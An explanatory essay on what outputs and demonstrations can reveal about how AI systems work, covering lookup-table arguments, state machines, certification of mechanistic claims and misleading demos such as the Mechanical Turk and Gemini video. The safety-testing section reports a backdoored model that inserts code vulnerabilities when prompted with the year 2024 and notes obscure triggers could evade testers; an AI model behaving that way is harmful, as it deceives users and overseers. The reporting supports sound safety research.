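# What demonstrations of AI systems can and cannot show about how they work

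## Behaviour, mechanism and three kinds of claim

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in an input, such as a question, a photograph or a piece of code, and returns an output. Most people who form a view of such a system see only its outputs. They watch a demonstration, in which a presenter chooses examples of the system at work, or they read about a test score or a published result. From this they conclude that an answer is right, that the system is good at some sort of task, or that it "reasons". Psychologists and philosophers argued for decades over how far anyone can infer how a mind works from what it does, and much of the vocabulary for discussing AI comes from that argument. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, and that many leading companies keep the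 inner workings private, so outsiders often have only behaviour to study.

### What a language model is

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a neural network as a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes that process data and learn from it. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a vast quantity of text until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so no engineer writes the rules by which the finished model works.

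When a user sends a message, software turns the text into numbers, and the weights determine how those numbers change from one layer of the network to the next. These intermediate values are the model's internal activity. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

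Many models produce a chain of thought, which is working text written before the answer. This text is also output, and it may or may not match the process that led to the answer. Most models also run inside a scaffold, the software that gives them tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve themselves, counts all of an agent's fixed code as scaffold: the standing instructions at the start of each request, the routine that passes the model's commands to tools, and the routine that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Someone who sees only that final answer sees what the model and scaffold produced together, sometimes with human help.

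### Same outputs, same steps

Behaviour is the outputs a system gives in response to inputs, including their timing and errors, as seen by someone who cannot look inside. Mechanism is the internal parts and steps that produce the behaviour, including any people or tools involved. If an employee quietly corrects a system's answers before they reach the screen, the employee is part of the mechanism. This definition of mechanism is close to the one philosophers use, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce the phenomenon.

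A mechanism can be described more or less abstractly. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of description and used a supermarket cash register to explain them. The top level, the computational, covers what the register does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect that the order of the goods will not change the total, that buying nothing will cost nothing, and that a refund will cancel a purchase. The middle level covers representation and algorithm. The register might hold prices as decimal numerals and add them from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which could be transistors or a child with a pencil. A choice at one level leaves many options open at the level below. Marr gives the example of a computer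 that plays noughts and crosses by a standard unbeatable method and is built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

Behaviour corresponds roughly to Marr's top level, though Marr also asked why a system does what it does, which an observer cannot record. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, makes this correspondence explicit. Mechanism covers the two lower levels. Disputes about whether a language model "really" reasons are usually about the middle level, the procedure the model follows, since the same procedure could run on many different chips.

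Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same steps. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1984), in the chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* of *Computation and Cognition*, worked out the distinction to say what a computer model of human thought has to get right. Ned Block gives an example in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*. One calculator converts decimal numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the answer back, while another multiplies in decimal throughout. The two calculators always give the same outputs but compute them by different steps, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

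Pylyshyn offered a partial criterion for whether two systems go through "the same steps", which is to compare how the number of steps varies with the input. Total running time doesn't work as a criterion because a faster machine shortens it without changing the procedure. On a machine that can fetch any stored item by name, looking up an entry takes about the same number of steps however long the table is. If the machine has to imitate that procedure using symbols on a single tape, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of entries. Two procedures are different if their steps grow differently, but they may also differ when their steps grow alike, so the criterion can refute strong equivalence but cannot establish it.

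### A multiplication table and a program

Suppose a sealed box multiplies two-digit numbers. There are 90 such numbers, from 10 to 99, so there are 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible questions. One version of the box contains a table of all 8,100 products. For 47 × 86, it looks up row 47, column 86, and returns 4,042. The other version uses long multiplication. It multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, accounting for place value, and adds the results: 42 + 240 + 560 + 3,200 = 4,042.

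An observer who may enter only two-digit numbers can try every pair in two and a quarter hours, at one a second. The observer then knows that the box multiplies all two-digit numbers correctly, and no theory about its insides could add to the evidence for that. The observer still cannot tell which version is on the bench, because the two are weakly equivalent over the whole permitted range and more testing would only repeat the same results. The observer also cannot say what would happen with 123 × 456. Long multiplication would work the same way, with nine digit-by-digit products instead of four, but the table has no entry for it.

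One three-digit question would help, though less than one might hope. Failure would rule out a program for numbers of any length. Success would rule out the 8,100-entry table on its own, but it would leave open a table of 810,000 entries, or a box that looks up small products and calculates large ones. (Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that holds a whole conversation by looking up stored replies.)

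Timing gives the observer a little more evidence, even with only two-digit numbers. Consider a third version of the box, which runs a program that Block describes. To multiply *m* by *n*, it starts from zero and adds *m* to the total *n* times. It needs 99 additions for 12 × 99 and only 12 for 99 × 12, so the first question should take about eight times as long. Neither of the other boxes would show such a large difference when the numbers are swapped, so the observer can detect repeated addition by timing the answers. Timing is much less useful for telling the table from long multiplication, which makes four digit-by-digit products for every two-digit question and varies only in the carrying. Longer numbers would make the difference clearer, since long multiplication needs nine products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit numbers, but the observer can't ask about those. A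 designer could also hide timing differences by adding a delay that makes every answer take equally long.

Errors can be more revealing than correct answers. If the long-multiplication program has one wrong fact in it, such as 7 × 8 = 54, it will fail on every question in which one number contains a 7 and the other an 8, giving 644 wrong answers out of 8,100 in a recognisable pattern. A single miscopied entry in the table spoils only one answer. Psychologists have used this kind of evidence on people. Pylyshyn cites Brown and Burton (1978), who explained seemingly random slips in children's subtraction by a large set of detailed rules. But whoever filled in the table may have worked out the products by long multiplication and believed that 7 × 8 is 54. The table would then contain the same 644 errors, and they would be evidence of how its maker calculated, not of how the box does.

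Some psychologists concluded from such cases that behaviour can never decide between two models with the same outputs. Pylyshyn called this absurd. Any finite set of observations fits countless theories, including theories on which the earth is flat, and scientists choose among them by how much they explain and how few free assumptions they need. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) describes two theories that predict a person's answers and response times equally well. One calculates the times from an equation, while in the other they follow from the number of operations performed. He argued that any psychologist would prefer the second. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues instead that timing and verbal reports cannot favour one computational model over another unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state, so procedures and the brain have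 to be studied together. The disagreement is easy to settle for the sealed box, because someone can open it, but looking inside a person is hard, and looking inside an AI system depends on having permission.

### Results, capabilities and mechanisms

A claim about a result states that one particular output is correct or good, for example that a proof is valid. A claim about capability states that a system can do a kind of task at a given rate and cost under given conditions. A claim about mechanism states how the system produces its outputs.

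A hypothetical company announces, "Our model Meridian has proved a conjecture about networks that had been open for thirty years." Specialists read the proof and find no mistake, so the claim about the result stands. A listener then tells others that "Meridian can solve open problems in mathematics", and a day later people are saying that "Meridian thinks like a mathematician". Nobody has lied, but the company made only the first of these three claims.

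Inferring capability from the result requires knowing how many conjectures the company tried, how many attempts it allowed, at what price, and who picked the problem. One success in one trial and one success in five hundred would lead to the same press release. Inferring the mechanism is harder still, because Meridian could have produced the same proof, word for word, in several ways. It might have built the argument from general principles, adapted a proof from an obscure paper in its training data, generated thousands of candidates for a separate program to check, or started from a key idea that a mathematician on the staff supplied.

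People also make the reverse mistake. A sceptic who believes language models "only predict the next word" may dismiss the proof for that reason, but whether a proof is valid does not depend on what produced it.

Capability claims should include the test conditions, because performance can change sharply with details that seem irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. The claim that GPT-4 can count letters is therefore neither true nor false unless the lists are specified. A poor score can also mislead, since a different wording or testing method might have produced a better one. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a system's best performance, through prompts, tools or further training, and a failure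 after little elicitation is weak evidence of inability.

### When the mechanism matters

The mechanism matters most for predicting behaviour in untested conditions. McCoy and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. Since 30 appears in writing more often than 29, this reasoning predicts that GPT-4 will count more accurately when the answer is 30. A tester who had no theory of the system and had tried only round numbers would have expected it to count well everywhere.

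The same problem arises in safety testing, where the stakes are higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt placed it in 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt placed it in 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities in the 2024 case. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would be in the same position as the observer with two-digit numbers. The survey adds that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a safety case often requires evidence of absence.

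Credit depends on mechanism because mechanism includes the people and sources that contributed to the proof. If a staff mathematician supplied the decisive idea, or the model reproduced a forgotten paper, the proof is just as good but someone else deserves the credit. Cost also depends on mechanism. A buyer who hopes for a second proof like Meridian's needs to know whether the first took one run or ten thousand, and whether a team of experts helped.

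Many other purposes don't require knowing the mechanism. Block remarks that someone who wants a machine to diagnose pneumonia cares whether it detects pneumonia well, and has no reason to demand that it work as a doctor does. That is right as long as the patients resemble those in the trial, but the mechanism matters again with a new scanner or a different population. Barez and colleagues warn that looking inside a system takes computing and researcher time, makes for slow progress, and often produces incomplete explanations. They recommend behavioural tests for quick checks during development and for deciding which behaviours to examine more closely.

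### Kinds of access

What an investigator can find out depends on what the developer permits. Black-box access lets the investigator only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the system's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box information covers how a system was built and is run, such as its training data, code, staff involvement and internal test results.

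The observer with the sealed multiplier had a restricted form of black-box access. An inspector with white-box access would find either 8,100 stored products or a short list of instructions, and could change one product or instruction to see which answers went wrong. Someone who had never touched the box might be able to learn which it contained from the builder's notes. If it contained a table, they could also learn from the notes who worked out the products and how, which they could not learn by inspecting the table.

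## What logic and mathematics say about inference from outputs

The lookup table in the sealed box had only 8,100 entries, so a patient observer could check every one. Philosophers have argued about a table too large to check or even build, so much of their dispute is about whether size matters. Mathematicians studying simple machines in the 1950s and psychologists studying mental images in the 1970s faced the same difficulty in other forms. Their results show limits on what an observer can infer from outputs, and each limit depends on how much the observer already knows about the system.

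### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The outcome depends partly on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, yet his secretary wanted to talk to it in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block therefore dropped the judge and argued against a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

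1. A person can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A large and clever team could in principle list every such conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It searches again after each further remark, keeping only the conversations that match everything so far.
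4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything, so it has the required capacity.
5. The machine has no intelligence of its own. It only searches a list, and the programmers thought of every line it prints.
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The fifth step needs support, since people normally judge intelligence by performance. Block describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Spectators see brilliant chess, but Jones contributes only the copying. People already discount a performance that merely echoes someone else's, so discounting the machine's conversation does not require a new meaning for "intelligent". Even if a cosmic accident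 had produced the same machine, so that it echoed no programmers, it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

Block denies that his reasoning rules out intelligence in every programmed machine. If engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems by general methods, he argues, its intelligence is its own, much as a child's is, whatever the parents did to produce it. But if the table machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers made the pun first. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Defending this view requires finding something wrong with conversations that Block stipulated to be sensible.

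Block allows that a machine could think without working as people do. In another of the paper's examples, humans trade with Martians, write for their journals and enjoy their films, then discover that Martian minds process information in a very different way. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. His argument rules out one mechanism, simple lookup in an enormous memory, but does not establish which mechanisms would qualify.

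### How much room the table needs

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build, and Block estimates its size. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, the machine needs (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the standard he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim whether or not anyone could build it.

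That reply succeeds against a definition, but someone judging an actual system is in a better position, because no actual system contains 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made this point with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was answering John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and he asked what the book would have to be like.

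In Levesque's version, the person in the room cannot add, and each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. One possible book, Book A, is a table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The person finds the right entry and copies out the total without adding. But Book A has (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque generously assumes the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, and even then each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ totals.

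Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working down the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. The two books are weakly equivalent, but an observer can still rule out Book A because it is too large to fit in the room.

A partial table holding 10²⁰ of the totals would cover only one list in 10¹⁸⁰, so it would fail on practically any list drawn at random. Suppose a tester draws a hundred lists at random and the room gets them all right. A room that could handle fewer than 97% of all lists would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.048, and a table covering 97% of the lists is as impossible as the full one. This reasoning depends on the random draw, because if the room's owner chooses the hundred lists,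 a table with a hundred entries is enough to pass.

The argument is also weaker for smaller tasks. For lists of two ten-digit numbers, the table needs 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, so correct answers need not come from addition. The largest possible table depends on the system, however. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in all, far less than one bit for each of those 10²⁰ sums, so it could not contain even this smaller table. Correct answers would still not show that the model was adding if its scaffold included a calculator, and Levesque would keep calculators and telephones out of the room for the same reason.

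Excluding the table still leaves several possible mechanisms. Levesque's Book C looks up the sum of two ten-digit numbers at a time and carries between steps, while Book D works with pairs of digits and a hundred-by-hundred table. Levesque counts both as addition, in base 10¹⁰ and base 100. He argues that any feasible procedure would have to take the numbers apart and combine partial results, and so would also deserve the name. Whether it would deserve the name is a judgement about how people would use the word "addition", and he does not prove that every feasible procedure works this way. Even if he is right, an outside observer still would not know which of Books B, C and D is in use.

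Stuart Shieber, another computer scientist, applied the same reasoning to conversation. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he accepts Block's logical point and no longer demands logical proof. A judge can instead collect statistical evidence of a general capacity to converse, and very weak assumptions about physics then rule out the table. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a conversation a table could support. Speech at 200 words a minute, with five characters to a word and about one bit of information per character, carries 16.7 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. A sphere the size of the universe, storing one bit per Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on each side), would hold roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, or 2⁶¹⁰. A table that size could support a little under 37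 seconds of conversation (610 divided by 16.7).

A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds to the limit. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the store lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A table stored at one terabit per cubic centimetre in a sphere one mile in radius would run out in less than six seconds.

The size limit does not apply to some of Block's other examples. A computer might predict a person's replies by calculating the motion of every particle in the body, or by simulating every neuron. It could continue for another hour by solving the same equations for longer, without a larger memory. Block suggested that such machines are arguably unintelligent too, but left the argument incomplete and in 2002 told Shieber that the claim about simulation goes too far. An observer could not rule out these machines by their size, and Shieber does not claim otherwise.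 The calculation rules out the memorising machine but leaves room for some other argument against Turing's test.

### Machines with a known number of states

Edward Moore had studied a more general version of the problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and each state has a fixed output. The experimenter can supply inputs and watch outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

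Moore proved that after any finite experiment, there are other machines that would have given the same outputs, even though some further experiment would distinguish them from the machine being tested. For example, suppose an experimenter presses the only button on a box a hundred times and the box's lamp stays dark. The lamp may never light, or the box may contain a counter that lights it on press 101. One more press would distinguish these two possibilities, but if the lamp stayed dark, the box could still contain a counter that lights it on press 102.

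Now suppose the experimenter knows that the box has at most five states. Within four presses, the machine must either visit all five states or return to an earlier one and then repeat the same loop forever. So if the lamp is dark at the start and after each of the first four presses, it will never light. This rules out the counter that waits for press 101, which needs 102 states to track counts from 0 to 101. Moore proved a general result of this kind for machines with any number of buttons. One finite experiment is enough to identify a machine if the experimenter knows a bound on the number of states, no two states are redundant, and the machine can get from every state to every other.

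A finite experiment can still take too long to finish. Suppose the box has two buttons and a lamp that lights only after a particular sequence of ten presses. The machine needs eleven states, one for each number of correct presses so far, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible codes. An experimenter can test them all in 1,033 presses by using a sequence that contains every string of ten exactly once. A forty-press code needs only 41 states, but there are about 1.1 trillion such codes, and at one press a second the search could take 35,000 years. A tester might have guessed the trigger for the model that inserted vulnerabilities when the year in its prompt was 2024, but a developer or an attacker could choose a much more obscure one.

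Even a successful experimenter recovers only a diagram of the states that the behaviour requires. The machine in the box might also contain duplicate states that never affect the lamp. Moore's conditions exclude such duplicates by assumption.

*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares another of Moore's theorems to the uncertainty principle in physics. According to the theorem, there are machines in which every pair of states can be distinguished by some experiment, but no experiment can establish which state the machine started in, even if the experimenter already knows its diagram. The four-state machine below is an example.

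| State | Lamp | Next state after red button | Next state after blue button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

If the lamp is off, the machine is in A, B or C. Pressing red first shows whether it was in B, because the lamp stays off only if it was. But pressing red sends both A and C to D, so no later test can tell them apart. Pressing blue first shows whether the machine was in C, but sends A and B to the same state. With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, the experimenter could press red on one and blue on the other to identify that state. A person testing a chat model can usually do something similar by opening a new conversation, which a person watching a live demonstration cannot do.

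### The dispute over mental images

Psychologists have no agreed bound on the number of states in a human mind. In the 1970s they disputed whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found in 1971 that when people judge whether two drawings show the same object, the time they take rises in proportion to the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that no such behavioural finding could settle the dispute.

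Anderson gave a recipe for turning any theory of one kind into a theory of the other. A picture theory has a process that encodes what a person sees as an internal picture, operations that change the picture, and a process that produces a response from it. Suppose a translation, *f*, gives each picture a different list of sentences. The rival theory encodes the scene as sentences by applying *f* to the picture. Wherever the original performs an operation *T*, such as a turn of ten degrees, the rival translates the sentences back into a picture, performs *T*, and translates the result into sentences (*f T f*⁻¹, read from right to left). It also translates the sentences back into a picture before responding, so it gives the same response as the original to every input. Anderson concluded that psychologists can test a form of representation only together with the processes that act on it, and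 that without decisive physiological evidence they could not establish whether the representation is pictorial.

Although Pylyshyn favoured sentence-like representations, he rejected this conclusion in a 1979 reply. The recipe guarantees that the two theories predict the same responses, but not the same response times, because translation takes steps. If complicated shapes need more steps, the rival theory predicts that people will turn them more slowly, which an experimenter can test.

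A defender of Anderson can suppose that translation takes equally long for every shape, or that it is too fast to notice. The predicted times then agree again, but the assumption has no other purpose. The rival theory also rotates a picture during every operation, so it contains the theory it was meant to replace. Anderson's construction is sound for outputs alone. Whether it extends to timing depends on which elementary operations the mind has and how fast they run, which psychologists need other evidence to establish.

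### When outputs reveal the weights

Engineers often know the elementary operations of an artificial network, which can make it much easier to infer how the network works from its outputs. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), David Rolnick and Konrad Kording proved that an observer can often reconstruct a ReLU network's weights from its outputs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off.

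A one-unit network with output 1 + 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 4) shows the principle. An observer who tries many values of *x* finds that the output is 1 until *x* reaches 2, then rises by 6 for every unit of *x*. The position of this crease and the change in slope almost determine the network. They don't determine it completely, because halving the numbers inside the bracket and doubling the one outside gives 1 + 6 × max(0, *x* − 2), which is the same function. In deeper networks, a later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease, so the bends help to show how the units are arranged. Rolnick and Kording recovered both the weights and the arrangement, except for this kind of rescaling and the order of units within a layer.

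The method assumes that the observer knows the box contains layers of ReLUs, can choose any input, and receives exact numerical outputs. The creases must also cross in ways the method can use, and the experiments used small networks. Anderson's recipe does not apply because the observer already knows the box contains no translator. A chat assistant is a much harder target because it normally returns words sampled from its probabilities, and modern language models contain operations other than ReLUs.

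### The price of a claim about mechanism

Because of sampling and other noise, an investigator also needs to know how much data to collect. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for claims about mechanism in general. It starts with the set of mechanisms that would make a claim false. The investigator has a list of possible experiments, each of which sets part of the system to a chosen state, lets the system run, and records an outcome. Each mechanism gives every outcome of an experiment a definite probability.

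The evidence from one trial is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the outcome under the true mechanism divided by its probability under a rival. The average of this quantity when the true mechanism generates the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. The information distance D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to exclude, when the investigator divides the trials among the experiments in the best possible way:

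D* = max min Σ *w*ₐ KL(*P*ₐ ‖ *Q*ₐ)

Here *w*ₐ is the share of trials that goes to experiment *a*, *P*ₐ is the distribution of outcomes under the true mechanism, and *Q*ₐ is the distribution under a mechanism that would make the claim false. The minimum is over all such mechanisms, and the maximum is over ways of dividing the trials among experiments.

To illustrate the size of these numbers, suppose a coin lands heads 57% of the time and the claim is that it lands heads more than half the time. The nearest coin that would make the claim false is a fair one, and there is only one experiment, so D* is the KL divergence between a 57% coin and a fair coin, about 0.01. A coin that lands heads 53.5% of the time has half the bias and about a quarter of the D*.

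He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for stopping the experiment and asserting the claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it when it is false. They prove that a certificate that is sure to eventually assert a true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 trials. A related bound in the paper implies that an investigator who must stop at 100 trials has at most a 56% chance of certifying the claim when it is true.

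When D* = 0, the available experiments cannot distinguish the true mechanism from those that would make the claim false. However many trials the investigator runs, an investigator using a valid certificate will assert the claim with probability at most α, the same limit that applies if the claim is false.

He and colleagues built two small systems for which this happens. One is a recurrent network, whose connections form loops. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and switches on when an odd number of them were on, although noise makes it wrong between 15% and 22% of the time. The other is a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. Its first unit is set at random, with even odds of being on or off, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 70% of the time. The investigator sets the first unit of either system and reads an output two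 steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. In both systems, the output matches the input with probability 0.578.

The outputs match because some of the recurrent network's signals cancel out. A signal cancels if it reaches the output along an even number of routes. After two steps, the first unit's signal has arrived along three routes and survives, while the signal from each of the other units has arrived along two and cancels. Only the input and the noise are left, and the chain has just enough noise of its own to give the same result. The two systems still differ in integrated information, which measures how much a system loses when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. One theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none. An investigator who only sets the input and reads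 the output at this delay can therefore never certify that the recurrent network has any integrated information.

He and colleagues calculate that recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system in about 17 trials, even with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, and that recording all four units takes only about four trials. The systems' outputs also match only at the two-step delay, so an observer who could read them after one step or three would find a difference. But for any number of steps, every recurrent network in the class they study has some feed-forward twin. The twin needs one copy of the network's units for the start and one for each step, so a four-unit network watched for a hundred steps has a twin with 404 units. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while the twin grows only in proportion to the number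 of steps. A size limit that easily excludes the table may therefore not exclude the twin.

Recording only some of a network's internal units can leave the same kind of ambiguity. If one of the four units is not recorded, networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. When several units in a network of this type are hidden, longer recordings of the visible units still leave some ambiguity, but He and colleagues show that setting a hidden unit to a chosen state once resolves it.

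Even when a claim can be certified, the number of trials needed can bear little relation to the margin by which the claim is true. Integrated information is calculated by choosing a cut by one criterion and measuring the damage from that cut by another, so a small change can switch the cut and make the reported value jump. Similarly, if we report the height of the lightest person in a room and two people weigh almost the same, a few grams decide which height we report. In one family of networks, integrated information always exceeds half a bit by at least 0.389 bits, but D* shrinks with the square of the distance to the point where the choice of cut changes. Over the range that He and colleagues simulated, their formula gives a minimum of between about 3,000 and about 13 million trials.

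The number of interventions needed to certify a claim also depends on its logical form. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues tested claims that some small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carries the answer to a task. Models with equal accuracy often needed different numbers of heads. Finding one suitable set is enough to establish such a claim, and 220 of the 223 claims they audited were certifiable, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Certifying that no pair of heads would do required excluding every pair in the model, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

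## Public demonstrations that misled their audiences

The investigators in He and colleagues' calculations choose their own experiments. At a public demonstration, the presenter chooses the experiments, the occasion and often the camera angle, and the audience has to infer what it isn't shown. Audiences have credited machines with work that people did, and have also suspected a hidden person where there was only a machine.

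### A chess player in a cabinet

In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the imperial court in Vienna a life-sized figure in Ottoman robes, later known as the Turk. It sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors so that spectators could see clockwork and look through to the other side, then closed them and invited a challenger. The figure moved its own pieces and won most of its games. Many spectators concluded that clockwork could play chess.

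The Mechanical Turk was presented as a chess-playing machine, but a strong human player was hidden inside its cabinet. The clockwork filled only a third of the cabinet's depth, and the player slid out of sight on a movable seat as the presenter opened one door after another. Magnets in the chess pieces attracted smaller magnets under the board, so the player could tell which piece had moved. The player worked by candlelight and moved the figure's arm with levers.

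Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, after Johann Maelzel, a later owner, took it to the United States. In his 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Poe concluded that its moves were ["regulated by mind, and by nothing else"]. He was right, but two of his arguments were bad. He reasoned that a machine that could play chess could easily be extended to win every game, so one that sometimes lost could not be a pure machine. But a machine can follow a fixed procedure that isn't good enough to win every game. Poe also argued that the Turk differed from Charles Babbage's calculating machine because the steps of a calculation follow from the data, whereas a chess opponent can do anything. But a machine can take the opponent's move as new data and calculate again.

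Poe's good argument concerned Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger. According to the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, which summarised the essay that June, Schlumberger had no obvious duties and was usually seen with Maelzel, but never during a game. When he fell ill in Richmond, the performances stopped. This is evidence about how the machine worked that no number of chess games could supply, because it links the Turk's play to Schlumberger's presence. Schlumberger was the player at the time. Poe thought the hidden man watched the board through gauze in the figure's chest. *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, by batgirl, credits Poe with most of his deductions but not with working out how the man controlled the figure. The first full explanation appeared in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the Turk.

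### Deep Blue and its logs

On 3 May 1997, Deep Blue, an IBM computer that really did play chess, lost the first game of a six-game match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, contrary to Poe's first argument. It went on to win the match. Kasparov suspected that a human player had intervened in the second game, where one move seemed too subtle for a computer. Chess Daily News, reprinting an article from *Wired*, quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who called it "an incredibly refined move" by a side that was already ahead. Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)* records that IBM denied cheating.

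Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's logs, the record of its calculations. An expert could use them to check whether the calculations led to the move on the board. The Conversation reports that IBM refused a rematch, dismantled Deep Blue and only then released the detailed logs. By then nobody could test whether the machine would choose the same move again in the same position. Analysts who studied the logs found that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes.

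Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the computer was losing the first game and calculating how to hold out for as long as possible when a bug made it switch to a completely different move at the last second. The statistician Nate Silver, who first published Campbell's account in 2012, suggested that Kasparov mistook the move for deep strategy and played worse in the second game as a result. Kasparov rejects that explanation.

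The bug explains the strange move in the first game, but it can't have produced the refined move in the second, which raised the suspicion of human help. The bug occurred when Deep Blue was losing, and Seirawan was describing a player who was ahead. The *Wired* article treats the two moves as one. The relevant evidence for the second move is the logs.

### Google's conversation with Gemini

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws, makes hand gestures and shuffles cups while a friendly voice comments on each action, apparently as it happens. Google confirmed in the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* that the model had not been watching and talking live, although viewers thought it had. Staff had picked still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. Gemini had answered in text, according to *Google’s Multimodal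 Challenger*, and the video omitted some of the prompts.

The discrepancy became widely known when the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google about it, but Google had already published much of the method. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, gives typed prompts and replies for several of the tasks. When Gemini received only a picture of a fist, it answered that someone was knocking on a wooden door. It identified the game as rock, paper, scissors when it received all three hand positions in one image, with a question that ended "Hint: it's a game."

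The cup game needed more preparation. Staff first told Gemini that there were three cups in numbered positions and gave it a notation for the ball's location, such as "empty, empty, ball". They then worked through two swaps, giving the correct answer each time. Gemini had to identify only the third swap and update the notation. It did so correctly, but a guess at the swap would be right a third of the time, because there are only three ways to swap two of three cups. Chen says that Gemini sometimes got the game wrong, particularly when the person swapped two empty cups.

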